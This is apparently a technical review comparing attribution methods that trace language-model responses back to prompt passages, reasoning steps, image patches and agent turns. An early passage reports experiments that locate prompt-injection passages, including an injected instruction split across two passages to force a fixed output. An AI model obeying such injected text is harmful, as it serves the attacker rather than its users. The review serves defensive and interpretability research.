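| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.72 | 411 |
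| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| Single text | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |

TracLLM matched a thorough Shapley calculation in about a fifth of the time. But the single-text method did just as well in about 1% of TracLLM's time, because each pass processes one 100-word passage instead of thousands of words. Since TracLLM includes the single-text method, some of its success probably comes from that method.

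The full search has an advantage in harder cases. With only one injected instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the malicious passages and the single-text method found 84%, averaged over three datasets. Wang and colleagues also split an attack between two passages. One gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea", and the other instructed the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. TracLLM found 95% of these passages and the single-text method found only 14%. For this test, they used GPT-4o-mini and compared the text of new responses because they didn't have the probabilities.

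Removing the passages that TracLLM picked tested whether they were responsible for the attack. On MuSiQue with three injected instructions, removing the five passages reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%. If an attacker inserts more copies of an instruction than the search can return, a user can delete the passages it finds and repeat the search until the response changes. With ten copies, this took about two runs on average.

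A search that discards groups can't recover from an early mistake. If a group contains one passage that supports the response and another that opposes it, their effects may cancel, and the search may discard both. MExGen has the same weakness with sentences. With leave-one-out, it may also never score the parts of two sentences that repeat the same fact, because neither sentence gets a high score.

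### Adding tokens until the prediction returns

One can also start from almost nothing and add tokens. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, look for the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model would still make the same prediction. They call this set a rationale. If $S$ is a set of earlier tokens and $|S|$ its size, the problem for response token $y_t$ is

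$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{y'} p(y' \mid S) = y_t$$

Finding the best set means trying an enormous number of combinations, so they use a greedy search:

1. Start with only the token just before the prediction, which most language models need in order to predict anything.
2. Try adding each of the other tokens in turn, and keep the one that raises the probability of $y_t$ most.
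3. Repeat this until $y_t$ is the model's most likely next token.

In the paper's illustration, the model should predict "bark" and the rationale so far contains "dogs". The search adds "loud" because it gives "bark" the highest probability, 0.41, compared with 0.13 for "hungry", 0.04 for "The" and 0.03 for "and". In an encoder-decoder model, the search can add either a source token or a prefix token at each step.

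The search always ends, because in the worst case it adds the whole context back. It also saves time because each pass processes only the tokens chosen so far plus one candidate. On GPT-2 Large, it took 0.3 seconds per prediction, while trying every combination took over a minute even for examples with short rationales.

Vafa and colleagues tested it on passages in which one earlier word determines the answer, as "Japan" determines "Tokyo", with an irrelevant sentence between the two. For comparison, they built rationales from other attribution methods by adding tokens in order of their scores until the model made the same prediction again.

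| Method | Average length of rationale | Rationales with no token from the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 38.0 | 1% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% |
| Gradient size | 22.5 | 6% |
| Average attention | 14.5 | 2% |
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 43% |

On the 40 examples for which the smallest possible rationale could be found, the greedy rationales were about 20% longer on average. All the methods nearly always included the word that determined the answer, but the non-greedy methods also included a lot of text that the model didn't need.

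The comparison favours the greedy search, which looks for short rationales and checks what is still missing after adding each token. The other methods fix their order in advance, so one necessary token with a low score can make the rationale very long. Other tests suggest that the methods differ less in how well they identify the most important token. In German-English translation, Vafa and colleagues compared the first source token that each method chose with word alignments made by people. Greedy search matched the alignments 64% of the time, compared with 63% for gradient size and 66% for average attention.

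A rationale can also leave out evidence the model had. In the museum example, the greedy search over whole passages would add A or B, recover "nine" and stop. The result correctly shows that one passage is enough. But if the opening time is wrong and someone deletes only the passage in the rationale, the model will still answer "nine", because it can use the other one.

### When the altered text is unlike real text

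All these methods assume that the model's response to altered text shows how it used the original. If the probability of "nine" falls after part of the input is removed, the model may have lost useful information, or the remaining text may be so odd that the model's predictions are unreliable. A language model learns from complete passages, so its training doesn't determine how it should treat one with half the words missing.

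Vafa and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-2 the single token "the", marked as coming from a later position in a text, with everything before it missing. The model's top prediction for the next word was again "the". A greedy search that relied on such predictions would choose tokens partly because they correct the model's poor predictions on incomplete input.

Ideally, a prediction from incomplete text would average over everything the missing words could have been. For a three-word text with the middle word missing, that is

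$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_k p(y_2 = k \mid y_1)\, p(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)$$

When many words are missing, the sum has too many terms to compute. Running the model directly on the fragment avoids the sum, but gives the right answer only if the model has learned to handle fragments.

Retraining can teach a model to predict from incomplete contexts. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a mixture of complete contexts and contexts with random tokens missing. For the incomplete contexts, they chose at random how many tokens to keep, then which ones. Keeping each token with a 50% chance would have left between 464 and 560 of the 1,024 tokens in 99% of the contexts, so the model would never have trained on the very short ones that a greedy search uses. Training took 15 hours on one GPU. Predictions on complete text didn't get worse, and the repetition of "the" disappeared.

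Fine-tuning greatly shortened the greedy rationales, from an average of 13.1 tokens on the original GPT-2 to 7.1. Even without fine-tuning, greedy search gave the shortest rationales of all the methods.

Retraining takes GPU time, and the resulting rationales explain the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Two models can predict equally well while relying on different words. This may not matter much to a researcher studying how language models work in general. But an auditor who has to explain a decision that a particular model has already made can't substitute a modified copy without showing that it behaves the same way. Someone who can only access a model through an online service can't retrain it.

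Replacing words instead of deleting them leaves the model as it is. *ReAGent* (2024) takes replacements from RoBERTa, a model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. It explains one predicted token at a time:

1. Give the input tokens random starting scores.
2. Replace a random selection of them with RoBERTa's suggestions and measure how far the probability of the original prediction falls.
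3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens relative to the others if the fall was large, and lower them if it was small.
4. Keep only a few of the highest-scoring tokens and replace the rest. If the original prediction is still among the model's most likely ones, stop. Otherwise, try another random selection.

*ReAGent* reports more faithful scores than seven other methods on six decoder-only models. However, the number of steps is unpredictable. The average ranged from 108 to 364 across four sets of results, and in three of these the standard deviation was more than twice the average, so some predictions took far longer than others. With random replacements, or random words of the same part of speech, the search often took thousands of steps and didn't give consistently more faithful scores. Plausible replacements clearly made the search faster, but it is less clear from these results whether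 they made the final scores more accurate.

Plausible replacements can also hide a word's importance. In a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, a model asked to fill the gap in "San ___" will probably suggest "Francisco". The text is then unchanged, so the trial shows no effect, however much the prediction depended on the city. If the model replaces "black" with "brown", the trial measures the difference between two colours rather than the effect of mentioning a colour.

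The simplest response to the objection is to remove larger units. A prompt with five retrieved documents still looks normal with four, and a news article with one sentence missing usually reads well enough. But removing a sentence can still change the meaning of the remaining text. *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. A removal method would then attribute both the loss of Charlie's address and the new false statement that John visits San Francisco to the middle sentence.

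Individual words depend on one another much more than sentences do. ContextCite's linear model predicted the effects of removal less well when the sources were words instead of sentences. The paper suggests these stronger dependencies as one possible reason, along with the larger number of words that a statement can depend on. The objection is therefore strongest against deleting single tokens and much weaker against removing whole documents.

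## Tracing influence back through the model's own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. The answer then depends mostly on the reasoning, so an attribution of the answer gives most of its weight to text the model wrote itself. A user who wants to know which parts of the prompt led to the answer also has to find out what the reasoning depended on.

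### Reasoning tokens absorb the attribution

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* to show the problem. They gave Qwen-3 8B a text with variable assignments such as "X2 = X1" scattered through it, so the model had to follow a chain of them to answer. The model answered correctly twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. They then used AttnLRP to attribute each answer to all the earlier tokens.

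| | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt's share of the attribution | 19% | 7% |
| Known evidence recovered | 26% | 9% |

Recovery is the share of the relevant assignments' tokens that rank among the top 10% of prompt tokens. The fall in recovery is more serious than the fall in the prompt's share, which is not an error in itself because the answer depends on the reasoning. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so after written reasoning the prompt scores were no better than chance at locating the evidence.

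The pilot used only one example, according to an appendix. The paper is also unclear about which method produced the recovery figures, naming AttnLRP in the main text and a removal-based method in the appendix. But the prompt's share also fell as answers grew longer in Cho and colleagues' experiment, so the general pattern is credible even if the percentages are imprecise.

A prompt word can affect the answer through a reasoning token in two ways. First, it changes the activations at that token's position, which affect later positions through attention. A gradient taken at the prompt's embeddings includes this effect because the backward pass goes through those activations. Second, the prompt word affects which token the model picks. The gradient misses this effect because the model feeds the chosen token back in as a new input, and no derivative connects that input to the probabilities it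 came from. Recursive attribution tries to restore this missing connection.

### Multiplying shares along a route

The method first attributes the answer, then attributes the reasoning tokens that received weight, and multiplies the two results. Suppose the attributions of an answer and of the reasoning behind it divide up like this, with a and b as prompt tokens:

| | a | b | Earlier reasoning |
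|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| **Reasoning** | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The answer gives 0.80 of its weight to the reasoning, and the reasoning passes 0.10 of that to a and 0.60 to b. The totals are

$$a: \; 0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.10 = 0.23 \qquad b: \; 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.53$$

Direct attribution gives a three times as much weight as b. After a second hop, b has more than twice as much as a, because almost all of b's influence passed through the reasoning. A weight of 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 remains on earlier reasoning. If each additional hop divided its weight in the same way, the totals would approach 0.26 for a and 0.74 for b.

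With a full attribution table, every response token can be a separate stop on the way. Let $A$ be the table with each row rescaled to sum to one, and with empty rows added for the prompt tokens to make it square. The entry $A_{ij}$ is then token $i$'s direct share from token $j$. Multiplying the table by itself gives the influence that passes through exactly one token in between:

$$(A^2)_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} A_{kj}$$

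The cube covers routes with two tokens in between, and so on. Adding all the powers gives the total influence:

$$R = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. An infinite sum like this could grow without limit, but here it ends. Each token depends only on earlier ones, so a route can visit each response token at most once. For a response of $m$ tokens, no route has more than $m$ steps, and $A^{m+1}$ is zero.

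After the earlier table for "Le chien est noir" is rescaled, the row for "noir" gives 0.67 to "black" and 0.17 each to "dog" and "chien". The row for "chien" gives 0.83 to "dog" and 0.10 to "Le", and the row for "Le" gives 0.38 to "dog". Tracing raises the score of "dog" for "noir" from 0.17 to 0.31. Nearly all of the increase comes through "chien" alone, and the path through both "chien" and "Le" adds less than 0.01.

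### CAGE

CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, applies this calculation to the output of any attribution method:

1. Attribute each response token to all the tokens before it, including earlier response tokens.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale each row to sum to one.
3. Start with the row of the token to explain.
4. Find the latest response token that has weight in this row. Remove its weight and distribute it according to that token's own row.
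5. Repeat until only prompt tokens have weight. To explain several tokens, add up their results.

The paper describes the rescaled table as a graph, with an arrow from each token to every later response token it influenced. Arrows may only point forwards in time, and the weights of the arrows into each response token must be non-negative and sum to one.

Under these constraints, the final scores on the prompt always sum to one for each explained token, because the first response token can take its weight only from the prompt and every later one passes on all the weight it receives. CAGE can therefore show how influence divides among the prompt tokens but not how much the prompt mattered overall.

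The paper tests CAGE with four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and five base methods, mostly at the sentence level. Its faithfulness test removes prompt sentences one at a time, highest-scoring first, and tracks the probability of the original output. RISE is the area under the resulting curve. Lower is better, because the probability should fall quickly if the top sentences are the important ones. MAS adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the sizes of the drops in probability.

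CAGE did better than direct attribution of the same output in all 120 comparisons, which covered three datasets. The average improvement was 16% on arithmetic word problems and 11% on the other two datasets. Some gains were substantial, such as on MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, where RISE for Qwen 3 8B fell from 0.305 to 0.230 with sentence removal as the base method. Others were tiny, such as a fall from 0.235 to 0.232 for a gradient-based method on another dataset.

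These comparisons show that tracing improves on attributing the final output directly. The paper doesn't compare CAGE with attributing the whole response, including the reasoning, so tracing may not be the only way to get this improvement. Attributing the whole response would also pick up prompt sentences that influenced the reasoning, though it would weight every reasoning step equally, whether or not the answer used it.

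For the word problems, the paper also inserted irrelevant sentences and measured how well each method covered the relevant ones. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. With sentence removal on Qwen 3 4B, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44. With integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.16 to 0.15. However, a relevant sentence counts as covered only if its share is within 50% of an equal share. The measure thus favours evenly spread scores, and tracing probably evens them out because it combines many rows of the table.

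One of the paper's examples shows how easily traced scores can suggest an explanation without confirming it. A model had to list three of five facts and chose the second, third and fifth. CAGE's attribution for the last two sentences of the response also gave weight to the second fact, which the model had listed first. The paper interprets this as the model keeping track of that fact to avoid repeating it. That may be right, but CAGE would credit the second fact whenever the later sentences drew on the first sentence for any reason, including its grammar or layout.

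### FlashTrace

CAGE requires the whole attribution table, which usually means running the base method once per response token. FlashTrace, a method from Pan and colleagues, avoids these repeated runs by treating a stretch of text as a single target.

It builds on two earlier methods, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-Token Interactions) and Information Flow Routes, which analyze each layer of a transformer. At every position, a layer's output is the sum of the vector that was already there, the vectors that attention heads bring in from earlier positions, and a vector from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. ALTI+, an extension for translation models, traces contributions from both the source and the prefix, according to *Tracing the Evidence*.

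As Pan and colleagues explain, this approach scores each vector $z$ by how much the sum $y$ would shrink without it:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $y$ is (3, 1), its size is 4. Subtracting a contribution of (1, 0) leaves (2, 1), with a size of 3, so the contribution scores 1. Subtracting (−1, 0) leaves (4, 1), which is larger than $y$, so that contribution scores 0. Like CAGE, this score ignores contributions that oppose the output.

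FlashTrace saves work by changing the order of the calculation. An attention head carries a vector $v_j$ from source token $j$ to target token $i$, multiplied by an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Since $v_j$ is the same for every target, the total contribution to a target span $S$ is

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, \alpha_{ij}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of target token $i$. The sum on the right contains only single numbers. FlashTrace adds these up first and then does the expensive vector operations once per source token, instead of once for every pair of source and target tokens. The full procedure is:

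1. Run the model once over the prompt, reasoning and answer, and keep the vectors and attention weights of every layer.
2. Merge the answer's tokens into one target by adding their vectors. Score every earlier token's contribution by proximity, add up the scores over all layers and rescale them.
3. Record $\rho_0$, the share of the scores that went to the reasoning.
4. Merge the reasoning tokens into a new target, with each token weighted by its score from the previous step, and score the earlier tokens again.
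5. Add the new prompt scores to the old ones after multiplying them by $\rho_0$, and repeat if more hops are needed.

If $s^{(k)}$ stands for the prompt scores from hop $k$, the result is

$$s = s^{(0)} + \rho_0\, s^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, s^{(2)} + \dots$$

In the worked example with a and b, $\rho_0$ was 0.80. FlashTrace stops after one recursive hop by default, so it would report 0.23 and 0.53 and leave out the remaining 0.24. In practice, it may leave out a similar amount. Over 100 MoreHopQA questions, the prompt received most of a hop's weight only after three hops. If the reasoning held more than half of the weight at both of the first two stages, more than a quarter of the total was still untraced.

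Merging the tokens first also changes the scores, because proximity isn't additive. Suppose two target tokens have the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and a source token contributes (1, 0) to each. If the targets are scored separately, the source gets 1 for the first and 0 for the second, for a total of 1. If they are merged, the target vector becomes (0, 2) and the contribution becomes (2, 0). Subtracting the contribution leaves (−2, 2), which is larger than (0, 2), so the source gets 0. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that opposite meanings could cancel like this, but saw no harm from it in their experiments.

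The FlashTrace paper also describes two types of observed failure. When many tokens each contribute a little evidence, FlashTrace spreads the scores thinly and may leave important tokens out of the top ranks. It can also give too much weight to formatting and connecting words. In such cases, the paper advises treating the results as a rough guide to the relevant part of the prompt, not as evidence about single tokens.

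### Did the extra hops help?

Pan and colleagues tested different numbers of recursive hops on MoreHopQA. They used RISE and MAS at the level of tokens, where lower is again better:

| Recursive hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

These figures don't support the paper's claim that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness. RISE is slightly worse with one hop than with none, and MAS is only 2% better. The test used 100 questions and the paper gives no margins of error for it, so these differences may well be noise.

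FlashTrace beat Information Flow Routes, which had a RISE of 0.146 on the same questions, but the version without recursion had already achieved that improvement. On this dataset, the gain seems to come from treating the answer as one target instead of averaging over its tokens. FlashTrace's lead over other methods is larger on some tasks that require following chains of variables, but those results don't separate the effects of recursion and merging.

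The design of the test may partly explain why the hops made so little difference. The test measures the probability of the entire response, including the reasoning, while FlashTrace starts from the answer alone. Most of the response's tokens belong to the reasoning, so a prompt token can strongly affect this probability by supporting a reasoning step that the answer doesn't depend on. Good tracing would give that prompt token a low score, which the test would penalize.

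Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with exhaustive tracing, which keeps every reasoning token separate and multiplies the full table.

| Method | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive tracing | 0.116 | 0.193 |
| FlashTrace, one recursive hop | 0.128 | 0.205 |

FlashTrace takes roughly a sixteenth of the time of the exhaustive method, but its RISE is about 10% worse and its MAS about 6% worse. The paper says that FlashTrace matches the exhaustive method, which overstates the result given the 10% difference. The exhaustive method also beat FlashTrace without recursion, so tracing may help more when the tokens stay separate. However, keeping tokens separate could improve the scores even without tracing, so confirming this would require results for the exhaustive method with zero hops.

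### Do the shares behave like probabilities?

Multiplying shares makes sense if they are treated as the probabilities in a random walk. The walk starts at the answer and jumps to an earlier token, landing on each token with probability equal to its share. From a reasoning token, it jumps again using the shares in that token's row, until it reaches the prompt. CAGE's score for a prompt token equals the probability that the walk ends there.

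The walk has no memory, so its next jump from a token doesn't depend on what the model used that token for. Suppose a prompt says that Tom has 7 apples and buys 5 more, asks whether he has more than ten, and tells the model to write numbers as digits. The model reasons that there are "12" apples and answers "yes". The 7 and the 5 explain why the token is "12" and not "9", and the instruction explains why it isn't "twelve". If each gets half of the weight in the row for "12", a walk that goes from "yes" to "12" will jump to the instruction half of the time, even though the answer doesn't depend on how the number is written.

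If the attribution for the answer assigns 0.80 to "12", and the attribution for "12" assigns 0.50 to the instruction, multiplying them gives the instruction a score of 0.40. But the model would presumably also have answered "yes" if it had written "twelve". The answer depended on the amount, while half of the attribution for "12" concerned how the amount was written. The product can therefore be misleading even when both local attributions are correct. Using a contrastive target for the second hop, such as "12" versus "9", would give the instruction much less weight, but someone would have to choose a suitable contrast for every reasoning token.

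Rescaling also passes all of a reasoning token's weight on to the prompt, even when the token barely depended on the prompt. This happens with a comma that grammar makes almost certain, and with a fact the model recalls from its training. In the second case, the prompt may have done little more than bring up the subject, but it receives all the weight that the answer gave to the fact.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents CAGE as a structured abstraction and doesn't claim that influence really flows this way. It points out that other methods also rely on linear approximations, such as attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights from one layer to the next. However, the common use of this assumption doesn't show that it is accurate.

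A deletion test can only check the assumption indirectly. RISE rescores the original response, so when the test removes a prompt token, the reasoning text stays the same and only its probability falls. But tracing is meant to capture how the prompt affects which reasoning the model writes. One could test this directly by changing a prompt token, letting the model regenerate its reasoning, and checking how often the answer changes. That would require many samples per change, because the reasoning also varies by chance.

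### What dropping the signs hides

CAGE sets negative scores to zero before it multiplies. Suppose an answer's row contains +1.0 for the reasoning, −0.8 for prompt token a and +0.2 for prompt token b, and the reasoning depends entirely on a. If the signs are kept, a's total is −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2, the same as b's. CAGE removes the −0.8 and rescales the other scores to sum to 1, which gives a 0.83 and b 0.17. Token a then looks five times as important as b, although its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

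Setting negative scores to zero can also hide support for the answer. If the reasoning raises an objection to the eventual answer, the objection gets a negative score. If a sentence in the prompt made the objection less likely, that score is negative too. The product of the two scores is positive, meaning that the sentence helped the answer. CAGE sets both scores to zero, which removes this contribution.

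The paper justifies dropping negative scores by showing examples without its constraints, in which some values grow enormously and signs flip from one step to the next. Growth is certainly a danger with raw scores. If each row's scores sum to 3, the total along ten-step routes can reach $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

But the scores grow because the rows aren't rescaled, and a row can be rescaled without removing its signs. Dividing each score by the sum of the row's absolute values would keep the negative scores and ensure that the absolute values of the final prompt scores never sum to more than one. Positive and negative routes could still cancel, but that is correct if their effects really do cancel.

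The paper's own comparison doesn't include this option. It tests three versions of the table, here with RISE for Qwen 3 8B on 100 MoreHopQA questions:

| Treatment of the scores | Sentence removal | Attention × integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution, no tracing | 0.241 | 0.364 |
| CAGE, negatives removed and rows rescaled | 0.186 | 0.351 |
| CAGE, negatives removed, not rescaled | 0.212 | 0.346 |
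| CAGE, raw scores | 0.214 | 0.354 |

With sentence removal as the base method, rescaling clearly helped, while removing negative scores made almost no difference. The second base method did slightly better without rescaling, although the paper says that relaxing either constraint consistently makes CAGE worse. On a larger model, Qwen 3 14B, the second method's tracing results were practically the same in all three versions. The evidence for rescaling is therefore mixed and depends on the base method, and there is little evidence that negative scores must be removed.

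### Images

Models that answer questions about pictures split an image into patches and treat them much like tokens. VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, traces influence from the response back to both patches and words. It builds a table $W$ of non-negative scores from the model's attention layers and divides the whole table by its largest entry to get $\hat{W}$. It then adds up all routes, with a discount $\gamma$ for every step:

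$$R = \gamma \hat{W} + \gamma^2 \hat{W}^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma \hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

Unlike CAGE, it doesn't force each row to sum to one, so a token that depended little on earlier ones also passes little on.

In one example, the relevant evidence was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest route through the model's reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all routes raised it to second, because many weak routes through words like "wearing" and "badge" carried its influence.

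The paper also reports a large average effect from removing multi-step routes from VTRACE. The deletion score for images and text together worsened from 0.187 to 0.273. This result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tracing through the written reasoning, though it looks like much stronger evidence for tracing than FlashTrace's hop test. VTRACE's table also contains links between prompt tokens, and the method gives higher final scores to tokens that many routes pass through, so removing the multi-step routes removes more than the influence of the reasoning.

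VTRACE also makes image scores comparable with text scores, because joint rankings tend to favour text. It masks all the image patches, all the prompt text, and then both, and measures how far the response's log-probability falls each time. It then uses Shapley values to divide the effect between image and text, and rescales the image scores to match the image's share.

### Agents and conversations

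An agent that calls tools over many turns creates longer chains, because each turn may summarise or reuse an earlier one. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, trace a statement back through whole turns instead of tokens:

1. Score the sentences in all earlier turns with an attribution method. Give each turn the score of its best sentence and keep the top three turns.
2. If a selected turn came from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
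3. If it is a tool's output, go to the turn in which the model called the tool.
4. If the model wrote it, attribute that entire turn to the turns before it, and continue to a maximum depth of eight.
5. Remove weak links, keeping only those with at least 85% of the score of the strongest link from the same turn.

In an airline example, an agent told a customer that travel insurance would give a full refund. Direct attribution pointed to the previous turn, a tool output that confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. Tracing led to an earlier turn where the agent had decided that the customer was eligible. Tracing back from that turn led to the customer's medical reason and to a tool's record of the insurance, and from that record to the user ID the customer had supplied at the start.

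Tokengeist uses scores only to choose which turns to examine next and doesn't multiply them along a route. The method therefore avoids exaggerated products, but it doesn't measure an early source's total influence. It can also miss a source if the turn that leads to it isn't among the top three.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, with a graph of the correct sources for each. Across four models, direct attribution found 11–38% of the original sources and Tokengeist found 82–94%. Part of this difference is due to the task, because a single attribution step cannot return a chain of earlier turns. Language models also produced the reference graphs, and people checked a sample and settled a small number of disagreements.

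GPT-4.1 was the agent in one of the two sets of conversations. Its internal computations aren't public, so the attribution scores came from open models that processed the transcripts. Tang and colleagues found that tracing improved the results whether or not the scores came from the model that had written the conversation, so the method is useful for finding where a statement's information appears in a transcript. It is weaker evidence of what GPT-4.1 itself relied on, because another model processing the same text may connect the turns differently.

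## Explaining a whole response in one backward pass

Integrated gradients repeats the backward pass at many points between a baseline and the real input, and FlashTrace runs a new calculation for each hop through the reasoning. Some methods instead use a single backward pass and change what it does at each operation.

An ordinary backward pass multiplies by a local derivative at every operation. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, that derivative is 0, so everything that led to $x$ gets no credit. Replacing the derivative with a different number can avoid this without any integration steps.

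### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output score and divides it among the numbers in the last layer. It then divides each share, known as relevance, among the numbers in the previous layer, and continues until it reaches the input. Researchers designed LRP in 2015 to score the pixels of an image for a classifier. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers, but only to score attention heads.

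LRP aims for conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total. In a linear layer, output $j$ is a sum of terms $w_{ji} x_i$, and each input gets relevance in proportion to its term:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{\sum_k w_{jk}\, x_k + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If one input contributes 6 to an output of 10 and another contributes 4, they get relevance 3 and 2 when the output's relevance is 5. An activation function has one input and one output, so it passes its relevance back unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the identity rule.

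*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that LRP can be computed in a single backward pass by multiplying each input by a gradient that follows modified rules at some operations. The identity rule replaces the derivative of an activation function with the function's output divided by its input. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, this gives 1/2 instead of 0. Multiplying by the input then gives $x$ a relevance of 1, even though the function is flat at that point.

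However, the result depends on how the function is written. The expression $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$ equals $\min(x, 1)$ for every $x$. At $x = 2$, the maximum is 0 and the constant 1 supplies the whole output, so LRP gives all the relevance to the constant and none to $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to LRP in 2017 with a similar example, arguing that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions.

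### How AttnLRP handles attention

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for the parts of a transformer that the basic rules don't suit.

One of these parts is multiplication. Attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.8 and the value is 5, the product is 4. Applying the rule for linear layers to each factor would give 4 to the weight and 4 to the value, which counts the product twice. AttnLRP instead gives each factor half of the product, which is 2.

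Another is softmax, the function that turns a position's raw attention scores into weights that sum to 1. If $x_i$ is a raw score, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R_i$ the relevance of that weight, the raw score gets

$$x_i \Big( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \Big)$$

Suppose the raw scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the larger weight has a relevance of 1 and the smaller one has 0, the rule assigns 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 to the first raw score and 0 to the second. The remaining 0.76 stays in a constant term (a bias) and never reaches the input.

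Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is justified because softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are 0, so part of its output isn't due to the inputs. Some earlier versions of LRP forced all the relevance back through softmax. In an example about Mount Everest, this produced scores up to $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4.

Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size. A linear approximation at the real input would leave about 99% of the relevance in the bias term, so AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance back unchanged.

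The evidence is mixed on whether sending relevance through softmax helps. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. When Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from Wikipedia texts in order of their relevance, AttnLRP scored 10.93 on Llama 2 7B and CP-LRP 7.85, where higher is better. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared both variants with leave-one-out scores for BERT. On short review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, but on longer reviews the two variants were about equal. Leave-one-out misses redundant evidence, so a low correlation with it doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong.

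AttnLRP can explain a whole response in one backward pass. Its scores divide up the model's output score, minus whatever the bias terms absorb. They don't compare the real prompt with any other prompt, so there is no second measurement to check their total against.

### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, don't send anything back as far as the embeddings. They stop at the attention layers, where the model compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position to decide how much of each value vector to use. For each token the model generates, the procedure is:

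1. Compute the gradient of the token's logit with respect to the attention layer's output at the current position. This gives a weight for every number in that output.
2. Measure how well the query matches each key, and rescale the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. For each earlier token, multiply the numbers in its value vector by their gradient weights, add them up, and multiply the sum by the token's rescaled match.
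4. Set negative results to zero and add up the scores over several layers.

For one layer, the score of token $i$ is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $z_y$ is the logit, $o_c$ is a number in the attention output, $v_{ic}$ is the matching number in the token's value vector and $\lambda_i$ is the rescaled match.

The rescaling makes a large difference. If three tokens have raw attention scores of 2, 4 and 6, softmax gives them weights of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, while Grad-ELLM gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Huang and Chan want to bring out tokens that resemble the ones the model attended to, because these probably contain similar information. But this gives the middle token half the weight of the top one, although the model gave it little attention. In their deletion tests on three classification datasets, the original attention weights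 did somewhat better than the rescaled ones on Llama and about as well on Mistral.

The paper says that Grad-ELLM works "without additional forward passes", which is plausible because the forward pass that generates a token already computes the queries, keys and values. The method also needs a gradient at every generation step, but this takes little compute. The attention output at the newest position can affect the next token only through that position, so the backward pass can skip the rest of the prompt.

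Grad-ELLM still has to run once per response token. The attention weights differ at each step and the method removes negative scores, so a single run on the span score wouldn't give the sum of the rows. The scores also belong to positions more than to input tokens, because in the higher layers a token's value vector already contains information from earlier tokens.

Huang and Chan chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model by trying up to five settings and keeping the best. They judged the settings by the same faithfulness measures they used to compare Grad-ELLM with other methods, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage in that comparison.

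### DeltaTrace

Liang and colleagues start from a difference that they can measure. DeltaTrace runs the model twice on the same response, once with the real prompt and once with part of the prompt masked, and then divides the change in the span score among the masked tokens:

1. Choose the prompt tokens to explain and the stretch of the response to use as the target.
2. Run the model on the real prompt and the response, and record the span score.
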